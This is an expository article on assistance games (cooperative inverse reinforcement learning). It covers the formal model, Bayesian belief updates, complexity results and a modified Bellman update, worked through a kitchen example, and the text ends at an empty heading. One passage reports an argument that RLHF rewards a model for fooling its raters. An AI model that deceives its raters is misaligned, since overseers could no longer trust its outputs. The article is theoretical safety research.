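# Solving assistance games: why the full problem is intractable and how researchers divide it

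## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working together, in which the two share one reward but only the person knows what earns it. Neither player can gain by working against the other, so the difficulty comes from the AI system's missing knowledge and the need to coordinate their actions. Researchers in AI safety and robotics use the model to study how a machine could serve a person's wishes when nobody has managed to write them down. They call the person "the human" and the AI system "the assistant", though many use "robot" or "agent" instead.

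*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A human and an assistant are cooking. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The assistant does not know which meal the human wants, and the human may not tell it directly. Malik and colleagues impose this rule to mimic the trouble people have in specifying what they want. On every turn, each player prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they produce the meal the human wanted, and 0 otherwise.

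### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the game as a tuple, which is an ordered list of everything one has to specify before play can begin:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The superscript $H$ stands for the human and $R$ for the robot, that is, the assistant. (The $R$ that stands alone is the reward function.)

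| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | states of the world | units of bread, meat and tomatoes prepared so far |
| $\mathcal{A}^H$, $\mathcal{A}^R$ | actions open to the human and to the assistant | add bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| $T$ | probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the counts rise by whatever the players added |
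| $\Theta$ | possible goals, or reward parameters; one of them, $\theta$, is the true one | sandwich, soup |
| $R$ | shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$ | 1 for completing the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0$ | prior probability of each starting state and goal | an empty counter, and one half for each meal |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor between 0 and 1 | below 1, a meal counts for more the sooner it is ready |

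At the start of the game, the goal $\theta$ is drawn from the prior $P_0$, and it stays fixed throughout. Only the human sees it. The human and the assistant share all other information: both see the state and each other's latest actions, and both know the prior.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen. The human's policy may use the whole history of play together with the goal, while the assistant has only the history to go on:

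$$\pi^H : [\mathcal{A}^H \times \mathcal{A}^R \times \mathcal{S}]^* \times \Theta \to \mathcal{A}^H, \qquad \pi^R : [\mathcal{A}^H \times \mathcal{A}^R \times \mathcal{S}]^* \to \mathcal{A}^R$$

(The star means a sequence of any length.) A pair of such rules is a joint policy, and its value is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards averaged over the goals in the prior and over any chance in the world:

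$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Both players maximise this quantity. For example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward arrives once, on the turn that completes the meal. A human who cooks alone beside an idle assistant needs three turns for a sandwich and four for soup, so the expected return is $\frac{1}{2}(0.81) + \frac{1}{2}(0.729)$, or about 0.77. A human and an assistant who both cook and never get in each other's way can finish either meal in two turns, for a return of 0.9. This is the maximum, because the sandwich takes three units of food and the soup four, and two players can add only two units per turn.

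Later papers vary the details. In the 2016 version the players move at the same time, whereas in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) the human moves first on each turn and the assistant sees that action before responding. Papers also differ on how much the human has to remember. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a human policy that depends only on the present state and the goal, and credits the 2016 paper with the result that some optimal human policy has this form. The corollary in the 2016 paper is weaker, stating that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the present state, the assistant's belief and, for the human, the goal. The difference can matter in practice, since a human who keeps track of the assistant's belief can stop using turns to give hints once the assistant has understood.

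### How the assistant's belief changes

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the human's possible goals, given what it has seen. When the human acts, the assistant updates this belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a human with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

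Malik and colleagues describe a human who picks her first ingredient as if she were cooking alone. If she wants a sandwich she takes bread or meat, each with probability one half. If she wants soup she takes any of the three ingredients, each with probability one third. The assistant starts at even odds and sees her take bread:

$$b(\text{sandwich} \mid \text{bread}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{3}} = \frac{3}{5}$$

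So the slice of bread only moves the assistant's estimate from 50% to 60%. Meat would have changed it by the same amount. Tomatoes would have made the assistant certain, because no one making a sandwich takes them.

The one half and one third in this calculation come from an assumption about how the human behaves, and a different assumption gives a different answer from the same observation. In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues report for this kitchen, the human takes tomatoes on her first turn if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. An assistant that knows she plays this way can be certain which meal she wants after one turn, even if she did nothing. The assistant's belief thus depends on the human's entire policy, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a distinctive feature of assistance games. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in solving them.

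### What the framework adds to learning from behaviour or ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in building an assistant that infers this function and then maximises it as its own. First, an assistant that learns from a person's mornings that coffee has high value would try to get coffee for itself, when she wants it brought to her. This is easy to fix by making the assistant maximise the reward she receives. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that a machine is learning from her may do better to slow down, explain, or show it where the spare coffee is.

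In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning chatbots, developers ask people which of a model's outputs they prefer, fit a reward function to the answers and train the model to score well on it. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the human in RLHF is an outside source of feedback, whereas in an assistance game she is a second player who acts in the same environment as the assistant, and the assistant's actions should complement hers.

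The case for assistance games rests on how an optimal assistant behaves when it is unsure of the goal. If a question would tell it which meal to cook, asking is worth a turn. Watching the human and accepting corrections are useful for the same reason, because both give the assistant evidence about the goal. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) begins its list of the properties of optimal solutions with an incentive to ask questions, and Russell's later slides add deferring to the human and asking permission. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a small example in the building game Minecraft. Their assistant had built the walls of a house too high, and when the human broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. They also argue that RLHF rewards a model for fooling its raters, whereas an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing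 from a false impression because its return depends on the true goal. These arguments assume that $\Theta$ contains the true goal. If the human wants an omelette and the prior gives omelettes probability zero, no amount of watching or asking will raise that probability. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), in a podcast interview, that assistance games are first of all an analytical tool. He did not expect that building current systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because current methods of tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough.

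### Where the name comes from

The idea is older than the name "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is the standard model of one decision-maker acting over time in a world it can see. In the hidden-goal version, an assistant sees every action a person takes but not the person's goal, such as the dish a cook has in mind or the folder a computer user is looking for. (The paper calls the person receiving help "the agent".) The definition includes the person's policy as a fixed part of the problem. That policy "need not be optimal in any sense", but it does not respond to the assistant's plans.

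Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human as a player rather than as part of the environment, and called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. They regarded the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL. The change matters because a human whose behaviour is fixed in advance cannot decide whether to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues list "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" as the two names under which assistance games first appeared, which is historically fair but overlooks this difference.

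Russell still used the name CIRL in his slides of January 2017. By July 2020, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, were writing of assistance games "also known as" CIRL games. The name most likely changed because researchers had moved beyond the kind of game that CIRL first described. Fickinger and colleagues were studying an assistant that serves several people with different wishes. Emmons and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that a definition Rohin Shah and colleagues published in 2020 allows for players who cannot see the whole state of the world. The old name also described the assistant's inference but not the help it gives. Many authors now treat the two terms as synonyms, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, meant as the simplest base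 case.

### Three tasks that go by the name of solving

Two standard models help distinguish these tasks. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a single decision-maker acts over time without seeing the whole state, and plans using a belief about it. In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several decision-makers share a reward but each observes different things. An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP in which the only private information is the human's knowledge of $\theta$.

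One task is to compute the best joint policy, for which a single planner writes the rules for both players before the human learns her goal. In the kitchen this is easy, because bread and meat belong to both meals. The assistant adds meat and then bread whatever happens, and the human adds the rest, either one unit of bread for a sandwich or tomatoes twice for soup. Either meal is ready in two turns with the maximum return of 0.9, and the assistant doesn't need to learn anything. Most games are not this easy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such a planner can treat the whole game as one POMDP, though a demanding one. They also warned that finding the optimal pair of policies "is not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game", since a real assistant must cope with a human whose strategy was not written by a planner.

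A different task is to take the human's behaviour as given and compute the assistant's best response, the policy with the highest expected return while the human's policy stays fixed. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. In the earlier example, the human who starts as if she were alone might add bread on the first turn while the assistant adds meat. A sandwich then needs one more unit of bread, and a soup needs two of tomatoes. The assistant assigns probability 3/5 to her making a sandwich and expects her to keep adding whatever her recipe lacks. If it adds tomatoes, it completes the soup a turn early or ruins the sandwich, for an expected return of $\frac{2}{5}(0.9) = 0.36$. If it adds bread, it ruins either meal, since she will add the sandwich's last slice herself. If it does nothing,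 she finishes a sandwich on this turn or a soup on the next, for an expected return of $\frac{3}{5}(0.9) + \frac{2}{5}(0.81) = 0.864$. Doing nothing is therefore the best response, though its return is slightly below 0.9 because she chose her first ingredient without regard to the assistant.

The remaining task is coordination. Nobody controls both players, so they must arrive at policies that fit each other. This can be hard even when both know the goal. Suppose the assistant has added meat and the human tomatoes, so that both know they are making soup, and one unit of bread and one of tomatoes are still missing. Either player could add either ingredient, and knowing $\theta$ does not settle who should add which. If they move at the same time and both add bread, they ruin the soup. Two policies can also be best responses to each other and still do badly. If the kitchen closes after two turns,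 neither player can finish a meal alone, so doing nothing is a best response to a partner who does nothing. That pair of policies is stable but has a return of zero.

The 2016 paper left coordination to future work, and its conclusion says that programming both players to follow one agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". Hadfield-Menell returned to the point in a conversation with Filan, where he put the word "solution" in air quotes. He explained that the model provides a way to work out how well a given human strategy and a given assistant strategy do together, and that biology and upbringing limit the human's strategy.

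Researchers mean different things by "solving" an assistance game. Malik and colleagues, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, mean finding the pair of policies with the highest expected return. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose subtitle includes "scalably solving assistance games", start with a fixed model of the human and look for a best response to it, then consider which human model to use. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies two separate learners, one informed and one not, that each improve their own policy over repeated rounds until the pair is close to the best available.

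## Why exact solutions are out of reach

The kitchen with two recipes is small enough that we can find its best joint policy by inspection. No known method can do this for every assistance game in a reasonable time, and strong mathematical evidence suggests that none exists. The problem is hard because the two players hold different information, the assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal, and someone has to decide how the assistant will interpret the human's actions. Researchers have proved results about each of these difficulties, but usually for problems slightly more general or more specific than assistance games, so it matters which problem each theorem covers.

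The theorems use complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of their description. By convention, researchers turn the search for the best policy into a yes-or-no question: is there a policy whose expected return reaches a given target? Four classes of problem matter here.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
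- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP: a proposed solution may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe all four are different, but the only proven gap that matters for the results below is between P and NEXP. A problem is "hard" for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the whole class.

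### Two players with different information

An assistance game is a special kind of Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that solving general finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete for two or more players, assuming that the game has fewer turns than states and that each probability and reward takes a constant number of bits to write down. Because P and NEXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem, whether or not P equals NP. Any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exact algorithms for a finite-horizon POMDP need only exponential time.

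The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a large grid can be filled with square tiles of given types, following rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the game, each of two players sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example if they saw the same square but named different tiles. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. The game is hard because its description is much shorter than its policies. A grid 1,024 squares wide has more than a million squares, but the players learn their positions one binary digit at a time, which takes 40 turns. The state records only how the two squares are related, not which squares they are.

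None of this proves that assistance games are NEXP-hard, because each tiler knows something the other does not, whereas in an assistance game the human sees everything the assistant sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do mention a "NEXP-hard bound" that comes from treating their game as a general Dec-POMDP, but the phrase is misleading because translating a problem into a harder one gives only an upper bound on its difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the three-player problem is NEXP-complete even when the players could work out the whole state by pooling what they see, so that property alone does not make assistance games easier. Their proof adds to the two-player game a third player who sees everything and can do nothing. An assistance game is easier because only one player has a secret, and that secret never changes.

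Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to replace the two players with one, following a technique that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had published for decentralised control. The single player is a coordinator who sees the state and both players' actions, but not the goal. On every turn, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule, which lists an action for each possible goal. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the assistant is to prepare bread, while the human is to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The human takes the action listed for her goal. The coordinator sees that action, rules out every goal for which the rule listed a different one, and issues the next pair of instructions. Every joint policy in the original game has a coordinator policy with the same return, so finding the best joint policy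 becomes a matter of solving a POMDP.

This reduction keeps the hidden state small. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator must account for everything each player might have privately observed, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the game. In an assistance game, the coordinator is missing only $\theta$, so the number of hidden states is $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$, the number of world states times the number of goals.

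The cost is a large set of actions. A decision rule picks one of the human's $|\mathcal{A}^H|$ actions for each of the $|\Theta|$ goals, so on every turn the number of instructions the coordinator could issue is

$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |\mathcal{A}^R|$$

In the kitchen, each player has four actions, so with two recipes the coordinator chooses among $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ instructions. With ten recipes, there are $4^{10} \times 4 = 4{,}194{,}304$. If the goal is a continuous quantity, the number of instructions is infinite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a person prefers paperclips to staples.

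Malik and colleagues point out that exact POMDP solvers handle large numbers of actions poorly. A standard solver works backwards from the last turn and builds conditional plans, each consisting of an action to take now and a shorter plan to follow after each possible observation. In the kitchen, the coordinator may observe any of the human's four actions. With 64 instructions, there are 64 one-turn plans and $64 \times 64^4$ two-turn plans, or about 1.07 billion. If the decision-maker had only the assistant's four actions, there would be $4 \times 4^4 = 1{,}024$ two-turn plans. Solvers discard plans that cannot be optimal, so they do not keep all of these, but the comparison gives an idea of how much computation the decision rules add.

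Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem has a much larger action space, yet they described computing an optimal joint policy as "significantly easier" than solving a general Dec-POMDP. This is fair for a long game with few goals but less clear for a game with many, because the reduction replaces one exponential with another. The reduction also doesn't place the joint problem in PSPACE, although finite-horizon POMDPs are in that class. That classification measures difficulty against the length of a table with an entry for every action, and the coordinator's table is exponentially long in the number of goals. Malik and colleagues later found an update rule that avoids listing the decision rules, but the remaining planning problem still involves a hidden goal.

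### Planning without knowing the goal

If the human's behaviour is fixed and the assistant knows it, decision rules are unnecessary. If the assistant also knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues differs only in that the assistant does not know the goal, so one would expect it to be a relatively easy kind of POMDP.

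Fern and colleagues proved that assistance with a hidden goal is, in the worst case, as hard as solving POMDPs in general. For both problems, deciding whether any policy achieves a given expected reward within a horizon roughly as long as the problem's description is PSPACE-complete. The assistance problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic effect on the world. This is surprising because determinism usually makes the problem easier. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) lists POMDPs with deterministic transitions and observations as NP-complete. Determinism does not help when the goal is hidden because the human may still choose her actions at random, which brings back the randomness removed from the world.

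The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about true-or-false variables in which "for every" and "there exists" take turns. Here is a small one:

$$\forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 : (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$$

In words, for either value of $x_1$, we can choose $x_2$ so that at least one of the two is true and at least one is false. This is true because $x_2$ can always take the opposite value. The two brackets are called clauses. Deciding whether a long formula of this type is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

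Fern and colleagues turn the formula into an assistance problem by making each clause a possible goal. The human picks a clause at random and keeps it secret. She and the assistant then give the variables their values in order. The human sets the "for every" variables by tossing a fair coin, regardless of her goal. The assistant sets the "there exists" variables after seeing the values so far. When all the variables have values, the reward is 1 if the human's clause is true and 0 if false.

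In the example, an assistant that always chooses the opposite of the coin makes both clauses true, so it is certain to earn 1. If the second clause is changed to $(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$, the assistant can no longer guarantee this. When the coin makes $x_1$ true, both clauses hold. When the coin makes $x_1$ false, one clause needs $x_2$ to be true and the other needs it to be false, so the assistant has an even chance of failing the human. Its best expected reward is $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{3}{4}$, and because this is less than 1, the new formula must be false.

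The same holds for formulas of any length. Since any clause could be the goal, the assistant can be sure of the reward only if it makes every clause true however the coins land. An expected reward of 1 is therefore possible exactly when the formula is true, so a fast method for solving hidden-goal MDPs would also decide formulas quickly. In this construction the assistant can see whether the hidden clause is true yet, but this does not help, because a hidden clause that is still false could be any of the false clauses, and the assistant had to satisfy all of those anyway.

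The hidden goal is essential to the argument, because an assistant that knew the clause would only need to make one part of it true. The argument also depends on how many situations the assistant must be ready for. If a formula has 40 variables and the players take turns, the coins can land in $2^{20}$ ways, more than a million, and a complete policy includes a response to each. This is why planning can be easier for a decision-maker who sees nothing. A policy is then one list of actions, short enough to write down and check, and Bovy and colleagues accordingly describe the problem as NP-complete.

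Fern and colleagues call the instances in their proof "quite pathological". The human tosses coins, so her actions carry practically no information about her goal until the episode ends, when it is too late to use it. Real people, by contrast, tend to move towards what they want. The theorem also does not settle the difficulty of the full game, in which the human plays well too. A human who wanted the clause $(x_1 \lor x_2)$ to be true would set $x_1$ to true instead of tossing a coin for it.

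A more informative human may not remove the difficulty. Bovy and colleagues showed that, for POMDPs in general, planning remains PSPACE-hard even if the decision-maker has a one-half chance of seeing the true state on every turn. However, their proof depends on the case in which the decision-maker never sees the state. Over 20 turns, the probability of that case is less than one in a million, so a policy that played badly only then would lose almost nothing. Such a construction shows that finding the exact optimum is hard, which matters less to a designer who would accept a policy very close to optimal.

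The 2016 definition of the game sums discounted rewards over infinitely many turns, which raises a further problem. Bovy and colleagues note that for infinite-horizon POMDPs, whether a policy can reach a given discounted return is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has. A planner can still approximate the solution, because discounting makes rewards in the distant future add very little to the return. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward on each turn lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 turns adds less than 0.01. A planner that can tolerate an error of that size can stop there and solve a finite problem, although that problem is still very hard.

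The undecidability result covers POMDPs in general, whose hidden state can keep changing, so extending it to hidden goals requires further proof. In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) studied a decision-maker in one of several possible environments, chosen by chance at the start and fixed from then on. In their running example, a deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and a player may draw as often as she likes before guessing which card has the duplicate. If she starts with probability 3/4 that it is card 2 and then draws card 2, her estimate rises to 6/7. A single draw can mislead her, but on average her uncertainty never grows, because the fact she is trying to learn does not change.

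A hidden-goal MDP has this structure, with one environment for each goal. Bordais and Raskin studied parity objectives, which are conditions on an endless run of play, such as eventually reaching a target. They gave an algorithm that approximates the best probability of success to any precision, although most questions of this kind are undecidable for general POMDPs. Deciding whether the probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 is still PSPACE-complete, but it takes only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. This question is therefore manageable for a large world with three possible goals, but becomes hard as the number of goals grows. Their results do not cover discounted reward, so they leave open whether the exact discounted question is decidable for hidden goals.

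### Settling what actions mean

The remaining difficulty appears even in a game with nothing to plan. Take a game of one round, in which the human sees her goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The human's policy assigns one of her $M_H$ actions to each of $N$ goals. The assistant's policy assigns one of its $M_A$ actions to each action of hers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the number of joint policies as

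$$M_H^N \times M_A^{M_H}$$

With ten goals and five actions for each player this comes to $5^{10} \times 5^5 = 5^{15}$, or about 30 billion.

Each half of the problem is easy once the other is fixed. If the human knows how the assistant will respond, she can compare her five actions for each of the ten goals, which takes 50 evaluations. If the assistant knows the human's policy, it can work out which goals each of her actions might indicate and pick the response with the highest expected reward. But an action that reduces the human's reward may be worthwhile only if the assistant infers the right goal from it, and the assistant has no reason to infer that goal unless she uses the action to signal it. Improving one policy at a time can therefore get stuck at a poor pair of policies, as it can in the kitchen that closes after two turns.

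*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that finding the best pair is hard even when the human's actions only send a signal. Suppose there are six equally likely recipes and the human can ring a bell once or twice. The assistant can bring one of three trays, and both players get a reward of 1 if the tray suits the recipe.

| Tray | Recipes it suits |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
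| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

With two signals, the assistant can use at most two trays, so the best joint policy uses the pair that suits the most recipes. Tray A is the best single tray, but paired with either of the others it suits only five recipes, while trays B and C together suit all six. Under this policy, the human rings once for recipes 1, 2 and 5 and twice for the rest.

The maximum coverage problem is to choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Any coverage problem translates into a signalling game like the one with the trays, with the same best value, so the limit also applies to joint policies. It also applies to random policies, because whatever the human's policy, the assistant has a deterministic best response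 that is easy to compute, and the actions in that response form a solution to the coverage problem.

The human and the assistant might avoid solving the problem in advance and improve through repeated play instead. The paper shows that this does not get round the limit either. It measures regret over $T$ rounds against a share $\alpha$ of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

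Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the human's goal in round $t$, which may change between rounds. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and the players eventually do as well as the benchmark. By the theorem, unless RP = NP, no algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can, for any $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$, keep its regret below a polynomial in the numbers of goals and actions multiplied by $T^{1-\epsilon}$, for any positive $\epsilon$. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and answers yes with at least some constant probability when the correct answer is yes. Most complexity theorists do not expect RP and NP to be equal.

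The proof uses a learning algorithm to solve coverage problems. Feige showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover much more than 63%. Given a collection of one of these two kinds, the proof builds the corresponding signalling game and runs the algorithm on it with randomly drawn goals. If the algorithm's regret were as low as the theorem forbids, its average loss would be close to zero after a polynomial number of rounds. The expected reward of the players' joint policy can be computed quickly in each round. If full coverage is possible, at least one of these policies will score clearly above 63% with at least a constant probability, and otherwise none will. The algorithm would therefore provide a fast randomised test for an NP-hard problem, which would mean that RP equals NP.

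This limit is on computing a good code, so it applies even when a single planner controls both players. Getting two separate players to adopt the same code is an additional difficulty. The limit could not be set below 63%, since the paper's own learning algorithms reach that share. The theorem still allows regret that falls more slowly than it specifies, or that shrinks only after exponentially many rounds, but neither would be much use in practice.

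The problem is hard only when the human has fewer signals than goals. If the bell could ring in six distinguishable ways without extra effort, each recipe would have its own signal and the assistant would only have to look up the right tray. People often have more possible wishes than convenient ways to show them.

Longer assistance games include this one-round game as a special case. (The one-round game takes two turns if the players move simultaneously.) Computing the best joint policy for an assistance game is therefore at least NP-hard. None of these papers proves exactly where the full problem lies between that lower bound and the NEXP upper bound for Dec-POMDPs.

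### What worst-case results leave open

A proof of hardness concerns the worst instances in a family of problems as they grow without limit, and small changes to the family can move it to another complexity class. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives several examples for Dec-MDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs whose players could work out the state by pooling their observations. Giving the players goal states to reach leaves the problem NEXP-complete. If no player's actions affect another player's part of the world or what that player sees, the problem becomes NP-complete. If, in addition, there is one shared goal state and every action reduces the reward by the same amount, the problem is in P. Assistance games rarely meet these conditions, because an assistant helps mostly by changing the world that the human acts in, and it learns by watching her. Small action sets alone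 don't make a problem tractable either. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* cites an older result that a simple decision by two agents is already NP-hard when one has two actions and the other has three.

Accepting a slightly suboptimal solution can make the problem much easier. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies a restricted model in which the human takes up helpful actions and can ignore the others without penalty. Optimal assistance is still PSPACE-complete in this model, but a simple policy that never plans ahead has an expected regret no greater than the entropy of the prior over goals, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty. In signalling games, by contrast, guaranteeing anything above 63% of the optimal value is also hard. This limit concerns the worst case, so an algorithm that guarantees only 63%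 on every game may do far better on most games of practical interest.

None of the theorems describes a typical assistance game, and it is hard to see how one could, since nobody has specified a probability distribution over the games that people and machines will face. A human who tosses coins and a bell with no meaning of its own are useful in a proof but are poor models of a person in a kitchen. Typical games might be easier than the worst ones because people's actions usually reveal a lot about their goals. They might also be hard for reasons that these constructions leave out, such as a state space too large to list.

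The number of policies is an even weaker guide to difficulty. In the two-recipe kitchen, the coordinator has about a billion conditional plans for the first two turns, but anyone who notices that the recipes overlap can find the best joint policy without searching through those plans. The hardness results make it very unlikely that a fast procedure could find the best policy in every game, but a planner can still exploit an overlap like this one where it exists.

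## Solving the whole game when it is small or has special structure

The human sees everything in every game that fits the 2016 definition, including games without overlapping recipes. Malik and colleagues used this fact to compute both players' strategies together without listing the decision rules that made the coordinator's problem so large.

### Choosing the human's action inside the backup

A POMDP solver works backward from the last turn, and each step is called a Bellman update, or backup. In the modified version, the conditional plans are for the assistant alone. A plan $\sigma$ has an action $a^R$ for the current turn and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each human action $a^H$. The solver stores the value of each plan as an $\alpha$-vector, a list with one number for every situation $s$, where $s$ consists of the world state $x$ and the goal $\theta$.

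Suppose the assistant has settled on a plan. The human knows the situation and how the assistant will respond to anything she does, so she can work out the Q-value of each action, which is the return she can expect after taking it:

$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The coordinator wants the decision rule $\delta$ with the highest average Q-value, weighting each goal by the assistant's belief $b(\theta)$. But the term for each goal depends only on the action that the rule lists for that goal. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each goal, and the planner can find these one at a time:

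$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_H\big((x,\theta), \delta(\theta), \sigma\big) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_H\big((x,\theta), a^H, \sigma\big)$$

The maximum on the right does not involve the belief, so the solver can take it while computing the $\alpha$-vector. This gives the modified update, in which the reward depends only on the situation:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

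For example, suppose that the kitchen closes after two turns and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The assistant plans to add meat now. On the next turn it will add bread if the human has just added bread, tomatoes if she has added tomatoes, and otherwise nothing. Her Q-values on the first turn are:

| Human's first action | If she wants a sandwich | If she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 0.9 | 0 |
| tomatoes | 0 | 0.9 |
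| meat | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |

So she adds bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. Finding these choices means calculating eight numbers, whereas the coordinator would have compared 16 decision rules. With ten recipes, it would mean calculating 40 numbers instead of comparing 1,048,576 rules.

The solver now chooses only among the assistant's own actions, which reduces the number of options per turn in the ten-recipe kitchen from 4,194,304 to 4. Malik and colleagues proved that the policy is still optimal, and that the time and memory for a single backup fall by a factor of order $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$. Planning still takes a lot of computation because each plan needs a follow-up for every human action, so the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of actions available to her.

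The maximum in the update assumes that the human never makes a mistake. To relax this, Malik and colleagues replaced it with an average over her actions:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)\big)\, Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

The human's rule $\pi_H$ can be any rule that depends on the Q-values, which account for the assistant's later behaviour. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_H)$ and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable human. In the example above, a human who wants a sandwich adds bread 97% of the time if $\beta = 5$, but only 45% of the time if $\beta = 1$.

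The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, however, and does not carry over to the average. A better follow-up plan can never reduce the return with a perfectly rational human, but it can with a noisy one. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and the human chooses between a right action worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, for an expected return of 0.993. If the assistant learns to recover a little from the wrong action, raising its worth to 0.1, the human chooses the wrong action more often and the expected return falls to 0.990. A solver that removes every follow-up plan that does worse in all situations may therefore discard part of the best plan.

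### How far the update reaches

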